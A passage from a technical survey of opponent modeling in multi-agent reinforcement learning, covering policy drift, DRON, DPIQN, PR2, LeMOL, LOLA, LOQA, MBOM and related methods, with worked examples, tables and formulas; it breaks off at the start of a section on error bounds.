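Lin and colleagues call the constant change in a learning opponent's policy "policy drift". Suppose agent 1 sees one opponent action per episode, and the probability of left rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 episodes. At the end, the frequency of left is about 0.50 over all the episodes, but about 0.77 on average over the last 100, with a sampling error of about 0.04.

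| Episodes used | Average estimate | Error from lag | Sampling error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

(The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.) Using fewer episodes reduces the lag but makes the estimate noisier. If the probability changes by $d$ per observation, the lag is about $dn/2$ for a window of $n$ observations, and the sampling variance is about $p(1-p)/n$. The combined error is smallest at

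$$n^*=\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $d=0.0006$ and $p=0.8$, so the best window is 96 episodes, which gives an error of 0.05. If the opponent changed eight times as fast, the best window would be four times shorter and the error would double. Observing eight times as many actions per episode would halve the error.

The lag can greatly reduce agent 1's reward. In the matching game, agent 1 should switch from right to left at episode 500, when the opponent's probability of left passes 0.5. The frequency over all the data does not reach 0.5 until episode 1,000, and by then agent 1 has lost about 150 in total reward. With a window of 100 episodes, it switches about 50 episodes late and loses about 1.5. Noise causes some further mistakes, but mostly while the probability is close to 0.5, when a mistake loses little reward.

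The formula is hard to apply because agent 1 does not know $d$, and an opponent can change quickly at one stage of its training and hardly at all at another. The best window also varies between situations. A situation that arises once every ten episodes provides a tenth as much data as one that arises in every episode, so its window has to cover more episodes, which increases the lag.

### Predictions as hidden features

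An opponent model can inform an agent's decisions without outputting a predicted action. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced the deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON), which attaches a second network to a Q-network. The second network converts a description of the opponent into a hidden vector that influences the Q-values. In the paper's two-player soccer game on a small grid, the description includes the opponent's latest move and how often it has made each of five kinds of move, such as approaching agent 1 or standing still. DRON therefore still depends on counts of past moves, in categories that the researchers chose by hand.

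One version, DRON-concat, joins the hidden vector to the Q-network's own features. The other, DRON-MoE, is a mixture of experts:

$$Q(s,a_1)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,Q_i(s,a_1).$$

The weights $w_i$ come from the hidden vector and add up to 1. The formula resembles the expectation over the opponent's actions, but an expert does not have to correspond to any particular action. Both versions can learn from the ordinary Q-learning loss alone. He and colleagues also tried adding an auxiliary loss for predicting either the opponent's action or its type. This loss was the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. The opponent was a hand-written program that played each game in either an offensive or a defensive mode.

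| Average reward in soccer | DQN | DRON-concat | DRON-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Predicting the action | – | 0.672 | 0.664 |
| Predicting the type | – | 0.669 | 0.672 |

The information about the opponent made more difference than the auxiliary losses, which helped only DRON-concat. He et al. suggest that the extra labels may not match how DRON-MoE's experts divide up opponents.

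The deep policy inference Q-network (DPIQN), which Hong, Su and colleagues (2018) present in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, always trains on the opponent's actions and needs no hand-chosen counts. It takes recent images of the game and computes two hidden vectors. One vector has to predict the opponent's action, and the network multiplies it into the other to compute the Q-values. The total loss is

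$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_Q+\mathcal L_{\text{pred}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}}},$$

where $\mathcal L_Q$ is the DQN loss and $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the cross-entropy of the predicted action. A uniform guess over five actions has a cross-entropy of 1.61, which gives $\lambda=0.79$. When the cross-entropy falls to 0.04, $\lambda$ rises to 5. The network therefore concentrates on prediction first and on Q-values later. One drawback is that $\lambda$ also depends on how predictable the opponent is. Against an opponent that chooses uniformly at random, it can never rise above 0.79 for long, however good the model.

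In a similar soccer game, DPIQN's average reward was 0.999, compared with −0.063 for DQN. Learning to predict actions probably explains little of this gap, because when Hong and colleagues removed parts of the loss, DPIQN reached the same reward by the end of training but took longer.

The opponents in these comparisons did not learn. Hong and colleagues also paired each method with a partner that was itself training with DQN. The DPIQN team earned an average reward of 0.829, compared with 0.529 for two DQN agents and 0.555 when agent 1 used the fingerprint method described earlier. This test is more relevant to policy drift, but it measured reward, not how accurately DPIQN predicted its partner.

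Hidden features avoid treating the most probable action as certain, because the Q-network can learn the average outcome for each kind of opponent. But neither DRON nor DPIQN has a joint-action critic, so their Q-values depend on both the rules of the game and the opponent's behaviour. Old transitions therefore remain misleading unless the features distinguish old play from new. Agent 1 also cannot insert an updated prediction into the target, which an explicit model would allow.

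### Predicting the response to one's own action

Wen and colleagues propose probabilistic recursive reasoning (PR2), which predicts how the opponent would respond to each action agent 1 might take. PR2 models the conditional distribution $\rho(a_2\mid s,a_1)$, whereas the models above estimate $\pi_2(a_2\mid s)$.

If both players choose simultaneously and independently given $s$, the two distributions are identical, because the opponent cannot react to a choice it has not seen. They differ if the opponent moves second. They can also differ in recorded data if both players react to something that $s$ leaves out. For example, suppose both players alternate between left and right in step, and $s$ does not include the previous move. The opponent then goes left in the records whenever agent 1 does. A conditional model fitted to these records would predict that the opponent matches whatever agent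 1 chooses, but if agent 1 broke the pattern, the opponent would not follow.

PR2 does not fit $\rho$ to recorded actions at all. It derives the model from agent 1's own critic:

$$\rho(a_2\mid s,a_1)=\frac{\exp Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)}{\sum_b\exp Q_1(s,a_1,b)}.$$

The model gives higher probabilities to responses that are good for agent 1. In the one-round matching game, it predicts a match with probability $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$ whichever action agent 1 takes. If the opponent actually goes left 20% of the time, left is worth 0.2 and right is worth 0.8, but averaging over the model's predictions gives 0.73 for both. The prediction would be the same for an opponent trying to avoid a match. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which builds versions of PR2 for discrete actions, notes that this response model may differ from what the opponents really do.

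Wen and colleagues give the correction needed for an exact policy gradient, which is to multiply each sampled response's contribution by the response's true conditional probability divided by $\rho$. A decentralised agent doesn't know the true probability, and without the correction, PR2 relies on the opponent wanting roughly what agent 1 wants.

This reliance can help when the players' interests coincide. Wen and colleagues tested PR2 in a game with a shared reward and two peaks, worth 0 and 10, where standard gradient methods tend to reach the lower one. Two PR2 agents found the higher peak, while agents with a conventional opponent model, trained online to predict the partner's most recent policy, settled on the lower one. In competitive tasks, PR2 beat every other method except MADDPG, and did particularly badly against it in a game of deception. Wen and colleagues attribute this to MADDPG's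 access to PR2's policies during training. PR2's tendency to predict favourable responses may also have contributed.

It is possible to fit a conditional model to real actions instead. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to summarise the states and both players' past actions in a random vector $z_t$. The model $\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid a_1,s,z_t)$ then predicts the response to a candidate action. Its loss at each step is

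$$-\log\hat\pi_2(a_2^t\mid a_1^t,s^t,z_t)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(z_{t-1},\sigma^2I)\big),$$

where $\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)$ is the normal distribution from which the method draws $z_t$. The second term penalises sudden changes in the summary. Increasing $\beta$ therefore has a similar effect to using a longer window, with less noise and more lag. Because Morri and colleagues fit the model to recorded pairs of actions, it can still mistake a coincidence in those records for a response.

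*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) depends even more directly on predicted reactions. Each agent builds private models of its opponents and differentiates its own return through them, so the models have to capture how an opponent's action would change if the agent slightly changed its own behaviour. A model that predicts the opponent's usual action well can still mispredict this change, especially if the agent has rarely varied its behaviour.

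### Sequence models

Many recent estimators process the history with a recurrent network or a transformer, which can weigh all the steps in a sequence against each other. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a transformer, and *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) combines several recurrent networks that each predict something different. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains agents to defend computer networks against an attacker. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) studies two players who compete for food in a maze and see only their surroundings. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) has agents play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma.

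| Estimator | Input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Own observations, actions and rewards | Others' observations and actions |
| Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues | Own observations and previous actions | Opponents' actions and observations, future states, own future rewards |
| *FOE-Dreamer* | Recent own observations and actions | Attacker's next action and target |
| Petran and Edelkamp | Recent own observations | Map of the opponent's likely destinations |
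| Morri and colleagues | States, both players' past actions, own candidate action | Opponent's action |
| Weis and colleagues | Own observations, actions and rewards | Own next observation, action and reward |

The first four do not need the opponent's private information when the agent acts, but they train on labels that a decentralised agent might not have. Petran and Edelkamp, for example, label each step with the location where the opponent next found food. The last two can train on what a decentralised agent sees. In the game that Weis and colleagues use, each observation includes the opponent's last move, so predicting the next observation also predicts the opponent's action.

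Weis and colleagues retrain their model from scratch in each of 30 phases, on all the data collected so far. By the last phase, the newest games are only about 2.6% of the training data. A model based on simple frequencies would therefore lag severely behind changes in the opponent's play. A sequence model can lag less because it can infer the kind of opponent from the current game. Suppose the opponent went left with probability 0.2 in half of the stored games and 0.8 in the other half. The best prediction for the first move of a new game is left with probability 0.5. After three lefts in a row, the 0.8 kind of opponent is $(0.8/0.2)^3=64$ times as likely as the 0.2 kind, and the predicted probability of left rises to 0.79.

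Old data are useful because they cover a range of opponents. The method is less reliable if learning takes the opponent outside that range. If the opponent now goes left 95% of the time, a model fitted only to the two earlier kinds of opponent will never put the probability of left above 0.8. Weis and colleagues train each agent against a wide range of opponents, with half its games against randomly generated fixed strategies and half against another learning agent. Wallace and colleagues and Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues use only fixed opponents, so their results do not show how well the models would predict a learning opponent.

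How a model combines its history also matters when the opponent's policy is fixed. In a navigation task, the transformer of Wallace and colleagues identified the other agents' actions with 85.7% accuracy when it used its latest summary of the episode, but only 61.7% when it averaged its summaries from all time steps. The likely reason is that averaging obscures the current situation, on which the next action depends.

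Petran and Edelkamp found that when they trained the opponent model alongside the policy, its early predictions were so noisy that the Q-network learned to ignore them, and it rarely started using them again after they improved. They therefore train the opponent model in advance on games between hand-written players. DPIQN's changing loss weight addresses a similar problem without separate training.

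A model that plays better does not necessarily predict its opponent better. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models that estimate the probability of an opponent's action from a record of past rounds. On six shared histories, a model trained to play well had a mean squared error of 0.131, down from 0.168 before training, but a constant forecast had an error of 0.052. Comparing an opponent model with a constant forecast is a simple check of whether the model has learned anything from the history.

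A sequence model that uses only the current episode cannot help in the drift example above, because agent 1 sees one action per episode and has to predict it before seeing any others. That example needs a model that also uses earlier episodes, as LeMOL's recurrent model does.

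## Opponent models that forecast how the opponent is learning

In the drift example, the opponent's probability of going left rises by 0.0006 per episode, so an average over the last 100 episodes is 0.03 too low. If agent 1 knew how fast the opponent was changing, it could add the missing 0.03. It might learn the rate of change from earlier training runs against similar opponents, as LeMOL does. It could also assume that the opponent follows a particular learning rule and use that rule to calculate the opponent's next update.

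### LeMOL's model of the learning process

Davies and colleagues assume that the opponent updates its policy once per episode. Within an episode its policy is then fixed, so its actions vary only with the situation and with chance. Any change in the policy from one episode to the next comes from learning. LeMOL handles these two sources of variation with separate long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks that learn what to keep in memory and what to overwrite. For episode $k$ and time step $t$, the model works as follows:

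1. When episode $k$ ends, a bidirectional LSTM reads all of it and produces a summary, $e_k$. The input for each step consists of agent 1's observation, action and reward, the opponent's action, and a signal for whether the episode has ended. "Bidirectional" means that the network reads the sequence both forwards and backwards, which is possible because the episode is over.
2. Another LSTM uses the summary to update a description of the opponent that it carries from episode to episode: $h_k=f(e_k,h_{k-1})$.
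3. During the next episode, an in-episode LSTM reads agent 1's observations as they arrive: $u_{k+1,t}=g(o_{k+1,t},u_{k+1,t-1})$. It starts afresh in every episode. Its job is to deal with partial observation, since an earlier observation may contain something that the current one lacks.
4. An output function turns the two descriptions into a probability for each opponent action, $\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid u_{k+1,t},h_k)$.

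The in-episode LSTM does not receive the opponent's actions directly, so a revealing move affects predictions for the rest of that episode only if its effects appear in agent 1's observations. Otherwise, the move does not affect predictions until the next update of $h$.

Davies and colleagues took the idea for $h$ from RL², in which an LSTM's weights stay fixed after training, but its memory changes with experience in a way that amounts to a learning algorithm. In LeMOL, the function $f$ imitates the opponent's learning algorithm. It takes a description of the opponent and a summary of the latest episode, and returns a description of the opponent after it has learned from that episode.

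The training data are learning trajectories. Each is the whole sequence of episodes in which both agents train from their starting policies to convergence. With $M$ trajectories, the model minimises

$$\mathcal L(\psi)=-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k,t}\log\hat\pi_2\big(a_2^{m,k,t}\mid u_{k,t}^m,h_{k-1}^m\big),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the parameters of all the networks. This is maximum likelihood, the same principle as behaviour cloning, and the only labels are the opponent's observed actions. Nothing tells the model what $h$ should contain. It has to find whatever summary of past episodes improves its predictions.

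In the experiments, each trajectory had 61,024 episodes of 25 steps, including 1,024 episodes of initial exploration. The summary $e_k$ had 128 numbers, $h_k$ had 64 and $u_{k,t}$ had 32. Training went through each trajectory in order, in chunks of 500 steps (20 episodes). If the error signal stops at the chunk boundaries, as it usually does in this kind of training, then training does not directly reinforce retaining information for more than 20 episodes. The model may still retain it for longer, because $h$ carries over from one chunk to the next.

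### Why one encounter is not enough

LeMOL needs several complete training runs. In each run, agent 1 and its opponent start again from their initial policies and train until both converge. The opponent model learns from the collected trajectories only after several runs, so agent 1 has no trained model during the first runs. Davies and colleagues list a batch size of eight for training the opponent model, and eight different trajectories would contain about 488,000 episodes, or 12 million steps.

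This is feasible in a simulator, where a researcher can reset the opponent, but much harder against a real rival, which learns only once and may already be partly trained when agent 1 meets it.

Davies and colleagues describe LeMOL as agnostic to the opponent's architecture and learning method. The model needs no formula for either, but it can only imitate the kinds of learning in its training data, and all the opponents in their experiments learned with MADDPG. Suppose a model has learned from earlier runs to add 0.03 to a 100-episode average to correct for its lag. If a new opponent learns twice as fast, the average lags by 0.06 and the correction covers only half of that. If the new opponent has stopped learning, the average is already correct and the model introduces an error of 0.03.

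There is also a risk that $h$ will learn little more than what opponents typically do at episode 10,000 or 30,000, which is enough to predict well if every training run follows much the same course. Runs with different learning speeds and outcomes would force it to rely on the opponent's behaviour instead. Another complication is that agent 1 plays differently once it has a trained model, so the opponent learns from different experience than in the earlier runs.

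### Taking a gradient step on the opponent's behalf

An agent that assumes a learning rule for its opponent does not need earlier runs. *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010) studies this approach in repeated two-player, two-action games. In a competitive version of the matching game, agent 1 earns 1 for a match and the opponent earns 1 for a mismatch. If agent 1 goes left with probability $p$ and the opponent with probability $q$, agent 1's expected reward is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. The gradient of this reward with respect to $p$ is $2q-1$, and the gradient of the opponent's reward with respect to $q$ is $1-2p$. When both players simply follow their gradients, their strategies circle around 50–50 without settling there.

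With policy prediction, agent 1 responds to a forecast of the opponent's strategy:

$$\hat q=q+\ell\,(1-2p),\qquad \text{gradient for agent 1}=2\hat q-1.$$

The prediction length $\ell$ is the assumed size of the opponent's next step. Let $p=0.8$, $q=0.6$ and $\ell=0.25$. Without a forecast, agent 1's gradient is $+0.2$, so it goes left more often. But the opponent is about to shift towards right, because agent 1 usually goes left. The forecast $\hat q=0.45$ changes agent 1's gradient to $-0.1$, so agent 1 also shifts towards right.

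Zhang and Lesser proved that if $\ell$ is small enough, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof covers all two-player, two-action games in the limit of very small learning steps. The result also holds if only one player forecasts and the other follows its ordinary gradient.

If $\ell$ is too large, the players can get stuck. Suppose both earn 1 for a match, and agent 1 always goes left while the opponent always goes right. With $\ell=0.6$, agent 1 expects the opponent to move to $\hat q=0.6$, so it keeps going left. The opponent likewise expects agent 1 to move to $\hat p=0.4$, so it keeps going right. Both earn nothing because each expects the other to switch. With $\ell$ below 0.5, they would start to change their policies.

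The method requires agent 1 to know its own payoffs, the opponent's current strategy, and either the opponent's gradient or its payoffs. Zhang and Lesser also built a practical algorithm, PGA-APP, that needs only agent 1's own rewards. It replaces the forecast with a correction to the estimated gradient $\hat\delta(a)$ of each action:

$$\delta(a)=\hat\delta(a)-\ell\,|\hat\delta(a)|\,\pi_1(a).$$

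The correction makes the probabilities of actions that agent 1 already takes often rise more slowly and fall faster. PGA-APP converged in all three benchmark games that Zhang and Lesser reported, whereas each of three earlier algorithms failed to converge in one of them. An agent may therefore get some of the stability of forecasting without an opponent model. However, PGA-APP does not output a predicted action, so it cannot supply the action missing from the critic's target.

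### LOLA with an estimated opponent

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* extends the idea to neural networks, in a method known as LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected returns. Agent 1 assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which takes an ordinary gradient step on its own return:

$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

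It then maximises $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$. The size and direction of $\Delta\theta_2$ depend on $\theta_1$, since what the opponent learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Policy prediction ignores this dependence, but LOLA uses it to steer the opponent. It does so by adding the following term to agent 1's usual gradient:

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

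The first factor measures how a change in the opponent's policy would affect agent 1's return, and the second measures how agent 1 can alter the opponent's learning step.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $-1$ per round if both cooperate and $-2$ if both defect, but can gain in the short term by defecting alone. Two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged $-1.06$ per round in this game, compared with $-1.98$ for two naive learners. In 81% of runs, the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

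When agent 1 cannot see $\theta_2$, it fits an estimate $\hat\theta_2$ to the opponent's recent actions by maximum likelihood, and calculates the opponent's next gradient step from that estimate. The opponent model is a behaviour clone with a learning step added. Agent 1 still needs to know the opponent's learning rate $\eta$, the inputs to the opponent's policy, and the opponent's rewards, which it uses to calculate $V_2$.

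Estimating the opponent's parameters instead of having access to them reduced cooperation in the Coin Game. In this game, each agent earns one point for any coin it collects but loses two points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters learned to cooperate, and about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters, which the researchers attribute to noise in the estimates. Naive learners collected coins of either colour indiscriminately.

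A model can predict the opponent's current action perfectly and still be badly wrong about how the opponent will change next, because two networks that behave identically now can learn differently. Suppose the opponent's probability of choosing left is $q=\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability, but agent 1 models it as $q=\sigma(2\varphi)$. Both forms can represent any value of $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. With the same small learning rate, though, one gradient step changes $q$ four times as much in agent 1's model as in the real opponent.

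LOLA is also unreliable when the opponent is not a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour. This can drive the agents away from stable fixed points, where their learning would otherwise settle.

However, a more accurate assumption does not guarantee a better result. In the LOLA experiments, a second-order agent that correctly assumed its opponent was using LOLA averaged $-1.17$ in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas an ordinary LOLA agent averaged $-1.04$ against the same opponent.

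LOLA also forecasts the opponent's policy after its next update, whereas agent 1's target needs the opponent's current policy. If the behaviour clone is up to date, adding a learning step puts it one update ahead of the policy the target needs. If the clone lags, one step may be far too little. In the drift example, the 100-episode average is about 50 updates behind, so a single correct step would recover only 0.0006 of the missing 0.03.

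### Forecasting the change in the action

Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the opponent's parameters by forecasting how its action will change. They start from the same naive learning step. If the opponent has a deterministic policy $\mu_2$, a small step in its parameters changes its action by approximately

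$$\Delta a_2=\hat\eta\,\nabla_{a_2}Q_2(s,a_1,a_2),\qquad \hat\eta=\eta\,\|\nabla_{\theta_2}\mu_2(s)\|^2.$$

The formula moves the action in the direction that increases the value given by the opponent's own critic, $Q_2$. In practice, agent 1 chooses $\hat\eta$ directly rather than calculating it from the opponent's network. Agent 1 then evaluates its own critic at $a_2+\Delta a_2$ when computing its policy gradient.

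For example, suppose the opponent wants its action to be as close as possible to agent 1's, with $Q_2=-(a_2-a_1)^2$. Agent 1's action is 1 and the opponent's is 0, so the gradient is 2. With $\hat\eta=0.1$ the forecast is 0.2, a small step towards agent 1's action. With $\hat\eta=0.5$ it is 1, the opponent's best response. With $\hat\eta=1.3$ it is 2.6, which is worse for the opponent than its current action.

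Bighashdel and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they combined this method with LOLA in a game where two agents have to leave a room. In the hardest version, setting $\hat\eta$ to 0.1 cancelled the effect of forecasting, and setting it to 1.3 made learning unstable. Forecasting actions added 24% to the training time per iteration, compared with 139% for a version of LOLA that simulates the opponent's parameter updates.

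The method uses centralised training, which supplies both the opponent's current action and its critic. A decentralised agent could start from an opponent model's predicted action, but would still need to estimate $Q_2$. Bighashdel and colleagues use the forecast only in the policy gradient. Their critic's target instead uses the next action from the opponent's target policy, as in MADDPG.

### Assuming that the opponent improves its own return

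Tian, Kladny and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model*, apply the learning step to the opponent model itself. Their method, TDOM-AC, assumes that every agent is trying to increase its own return. Agent 1 therefore updates the parameters $\psi$ of its opponent model as if the model were the opponent's policy:

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\eta\,\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb E_{a_1\sim\pi_1,\,a_2\sim\hat\pi_2}\big[Q_2(s,a_1,a_2)-\alpha\log\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\big].$$

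The second term rewards spread-out predictions, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The changes accumulate from one update to the next, whereas LOLA calculates a temporary step and then returns to the fitted model.

TDOM-AC does not use the opponent's recorded actions as labels. If agent 1's policy and the opponent's critic stay the same for long enough, the model approaches

$$\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\bar Q_2(s,a_2)/\alpha\big),$$

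where $\bar Q_2$ is the opponent's critic averaged over agent 1's actions. Take the matching game in which both players earn 1 for a match, and let agent 1 go left 80% of the time. Left is worth 0.8 to the opponent and right is worth 0.2. With $\alpha=1$, the value that Tian and colleagues used, the model predicts left with probability 0.65. If the opponent has a fixed policy and goes left only 20% of the time, the model's prediction remains 0.65 however often the opponent goes right. A behaviour clone would gradually learn the correct figure.

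Agents with several opponents face another problem. Suppose agent 1 models two opponents, and one's gain is always the other's loss. If the model is trained to increase the sum of their critics' values, that sum is zero whatever it predicts. Only the spreading term then has any effect, and it pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities. Tian and colleagues fix this by adjusting each opponent's predicted action to increase the value given by that opponent's own critic, while taking the other agents' actions from the replay buffer.

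In a task where three agents cooperate to cover three landmarks, TDOM-AC predicted the others' actions more accurately than PR2. The test favours TDOM-AC because the agents trained together and were improving their returns. TDOM-AC also needs the other agents' rewards to train their critics. Tian and colleagues leave a version without centralised training to future work.

### Predicting actions from the opponent's Q-values

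Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, make a related assumption without simulating any learning steps. LOQA, short for "learning with opponent Q-learning awareness", assumes that the opponent's action probabilities are a softmax of its Q-values:

$$\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q_2(s,a_2)}{\sum_b\exp Q_2(s,b)}.$$

PR2 uses the same formula with agent 1's own critic. LOQA uses the opponent's values, so it can also represent an opponent with conflicting interests.

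Agent 1 can influence these values through its own policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if agent 1 starts to defect whenever the opponent has defected, defection becomes less valuable to the opponent, and the softmax gives it a lower probability. LOQA estimates this effect from the returns in recorded play, without requiring the opponent's step size, and includes it in agent 1's policy gradient.

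This means LOQA needs less computation than methods that calculate the opponent's updates. Aghajohari and colleagues compared it with the method of *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a version of LOLA designed so that the result does not depend on how a network represents its policy. On a small Coin Game board, LOQA learned to cooperate in two hours of training, while the earlier method took eight.

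Aghajohari and colleagues call LOQA decentralised, but the version they describe has access to the opponent's real Q-function. They suggest that agent 1 can use its own estimate instead. However, agent 1 would need the opponent's rewards to learn that estimate in the usual way.

The formula also assumes a particular relationship between the opponent's Q-values and how randomly it acts. In the matching game above, where left is worth 0.8 to the opponent and right is worth 0.2, the formula predicts left with probability 0.65. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which strategies are best, but it raises the prediction to 0.998. A greedy opponent would choose left every time in either case. Agent 1 could correct for this by dividing the Q-values by a temperature fitted to the opponent's observed actions.

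Changing the temperature does not help if the opponent's choices do not follow its action values at all. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape such opponents, and they designed it only for discrete actions.

### Imagining several levels of improvement

Agent 1 may not know how far the opponent's learning has progressed, or whether it is learning at all. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with MBOM, a method that keeps several opponent models and weights them by how well they predict. Agent 1 first trains its policy against a variety of opponents. During this stage it also learns a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and both players' rewards, and a level-0 opponent model, which is trained to imitate the opponents' actions.

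When agent 1 meets a new opponent, it repeats the following steps:

1. It fine-tunes the level-0 model on the opponent's latest actions.
2. It uses the environment model to imagine how the opponent could do better. For each possible opponent action, it simulates random sequences of further opponent actions, while its own policy responds to the level-0 predictions. It then picks the opponent action that began the best sequence for the opponent.
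3. It fine-tunes a copy of the level-0 model on these improved actions, which produces the level-1 model. Repeating the simulation with the level-1 predictions gives level 2, and so on.
4. It weights the levels by how well they predicted the opponent's real actions.

The weights come from Bayes' rule. If level $m$ has weight $w_m$ before the opponent takes action $a_2$, its new weight is

$$w_m'=\frac{w_m\,\hat\pi_2^{(m)}(a_2\mid s)}{\sum_j w_j\,\hat\pi_2^{(j)}(a_2\mid s)}.$$

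Suppose three levels assign left probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and agent 1 starts with equal weights. The combined prediction is 0.53. If the opponent goes left, the weights become 0.125, 0.3125 and 0.5625, and the combined prediction in the same situation rises to 0.69. Yu and colleagues smooth the weights with moving averages, so that recent actions count for more and one surprising move has less influence.

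To use MBOM, agent 1 does not need to know the opponent's learning algorithm or step size, because MBOM uses a range of levels instead. If the opponent is fixed, MBOM can put most of the weight on level 0. The method does assume that a learning opponent moves towards better responses to agent 1's policy. If the opponent changes in some other direction, the higher levels do not help and agent 1 has to rely on the level-0 clone, which lags behind the opponent. The combined prediction also cannot fall outside the range of the individual levels' predictions. Adding levels widens that range but also increases the error bound that Yu and colleagues derive.

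Agent 1 also needs the opponent's rewards during the preparation, unless it can infer them from its own rewards. An inaccurate environment model can make a poor action look like an improvement. Yu and colleagues note that longer simulations give a more accurate evaluation of each action if the model is perfect, but in practice errors build up and the amount of computation grows exponentially with simulation length.

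### When the assumed reward or step size is wrong

| Method | Opponent's reward | Assumed learning behaviour | Opponent's step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeMOL | Not needed | Similar to earlier runs | Not needed |
| Policy prediction | Needed, unless its gradient is known | Gradient ascent | Assumed |
| LOLA with an estimated opponent | Needed | One naive gradient step | Assumed |
| Off-policy action anticipation | Needed for its critic | Gradient step, converted to an action change | Assumed |
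| TDOM-AC | Needed for its critic | Steady improvement of its own return | Set by the model's learning rate |
| LOQA | Needed, unless its Q-values are known | Softmax of its Q-values | Not needed |
| MBOM | Needed in preparation | Better and better responses to agent 1 | Not needed |

The opponent's reward is often the hardest of these for a decentralised agent to obtain. If the players share a reward, agent 1 already has it. In a zero-sum game, agent 1 can reverse the sign of its own reward. In other games, it has to observe the opponent's reward or guess it.

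A forecast based on a wrong guess about the opponent's goal can be worse than no forecast. In the matching game with $p=0.8$ and $q=0.6$, an opponent that wants to match has a gradient of $+0.6$. With a step size of 0.25, its probability of left rises from 0.6 to 0.75. An agent that assumes the opponent wants to avoid a match will predict 0.45, an error of 0.30. Leaving the estimate at 0.6 would give an error of 0.15.

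Mistakes about the step size are less serious when the direction is right. Suppose the opponent's real step is $\ell$, agent 1 assumes $\hat\ell$, and the gradient is $g$. The forecast has an error of $|\hat\ell-\ell|\,|g|$, while predicting no change gives an error of $\ell|g|$. Forecasting is therefore more accurate when $0 < \hat\ell < 2\ell$. This favours a cautious forecast, because only a large overestimate of the step can make forecasting worse than predicting no change.

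### Inferring the learning rule from context

A sequence model can learn how opponents adapt, and Weis and colleagues present theirs as an alternative to fixed assumptions about how another agent learns. Some opponents in its training adapt during the game, so it can learn to recognise adaptation from the history of play.

Context can reveal a learning rule. Suppose that half of the opponents in the training data repeat an action that has just been rewarded with probability 0.9, while the other half ignore rewards and repeat their actions with probability 0.5. If a new opponent repeats a rewarded action five times in a row, it is $(0.9/0.5)^5\approx19$ times as likely to be the kind that responds to reward as the kind that ignores it. The predicted probability that it repeats the next rewarded action is then 0.88. The model's input needs to include only the opponent's actions and some indication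 of which ones were rewarded. If agent 1 cannot observe the opponent's rewards, it has to infer them from other parts of the history.

Like LeMOL, the model of Weis and colleagues needs training data that include similar learners. But it tracks adaptation within one game, while LeMOL's $h$ tracks policy updates across thousands of episodes.

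## Error bounds on the accuracy a model needs

An error in the opponent model causes an error in every target that uses it. For a single target, this error is easy to calculate. Errors accumulate over a long game, and researchers have mostly studied this with worst-case bounds. These bounds require very accurate models, often more accurate than agent 1 needs to choose good actions.

### The error in one target

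Let $e$ be the total variation distance between the opponent's real action probabilities in the next situation and the model's. This is half the summed absolute difference between them, so it runs from 0 to 1. If agent 1 averages the critic over the predicted probabilities, the error in its target is

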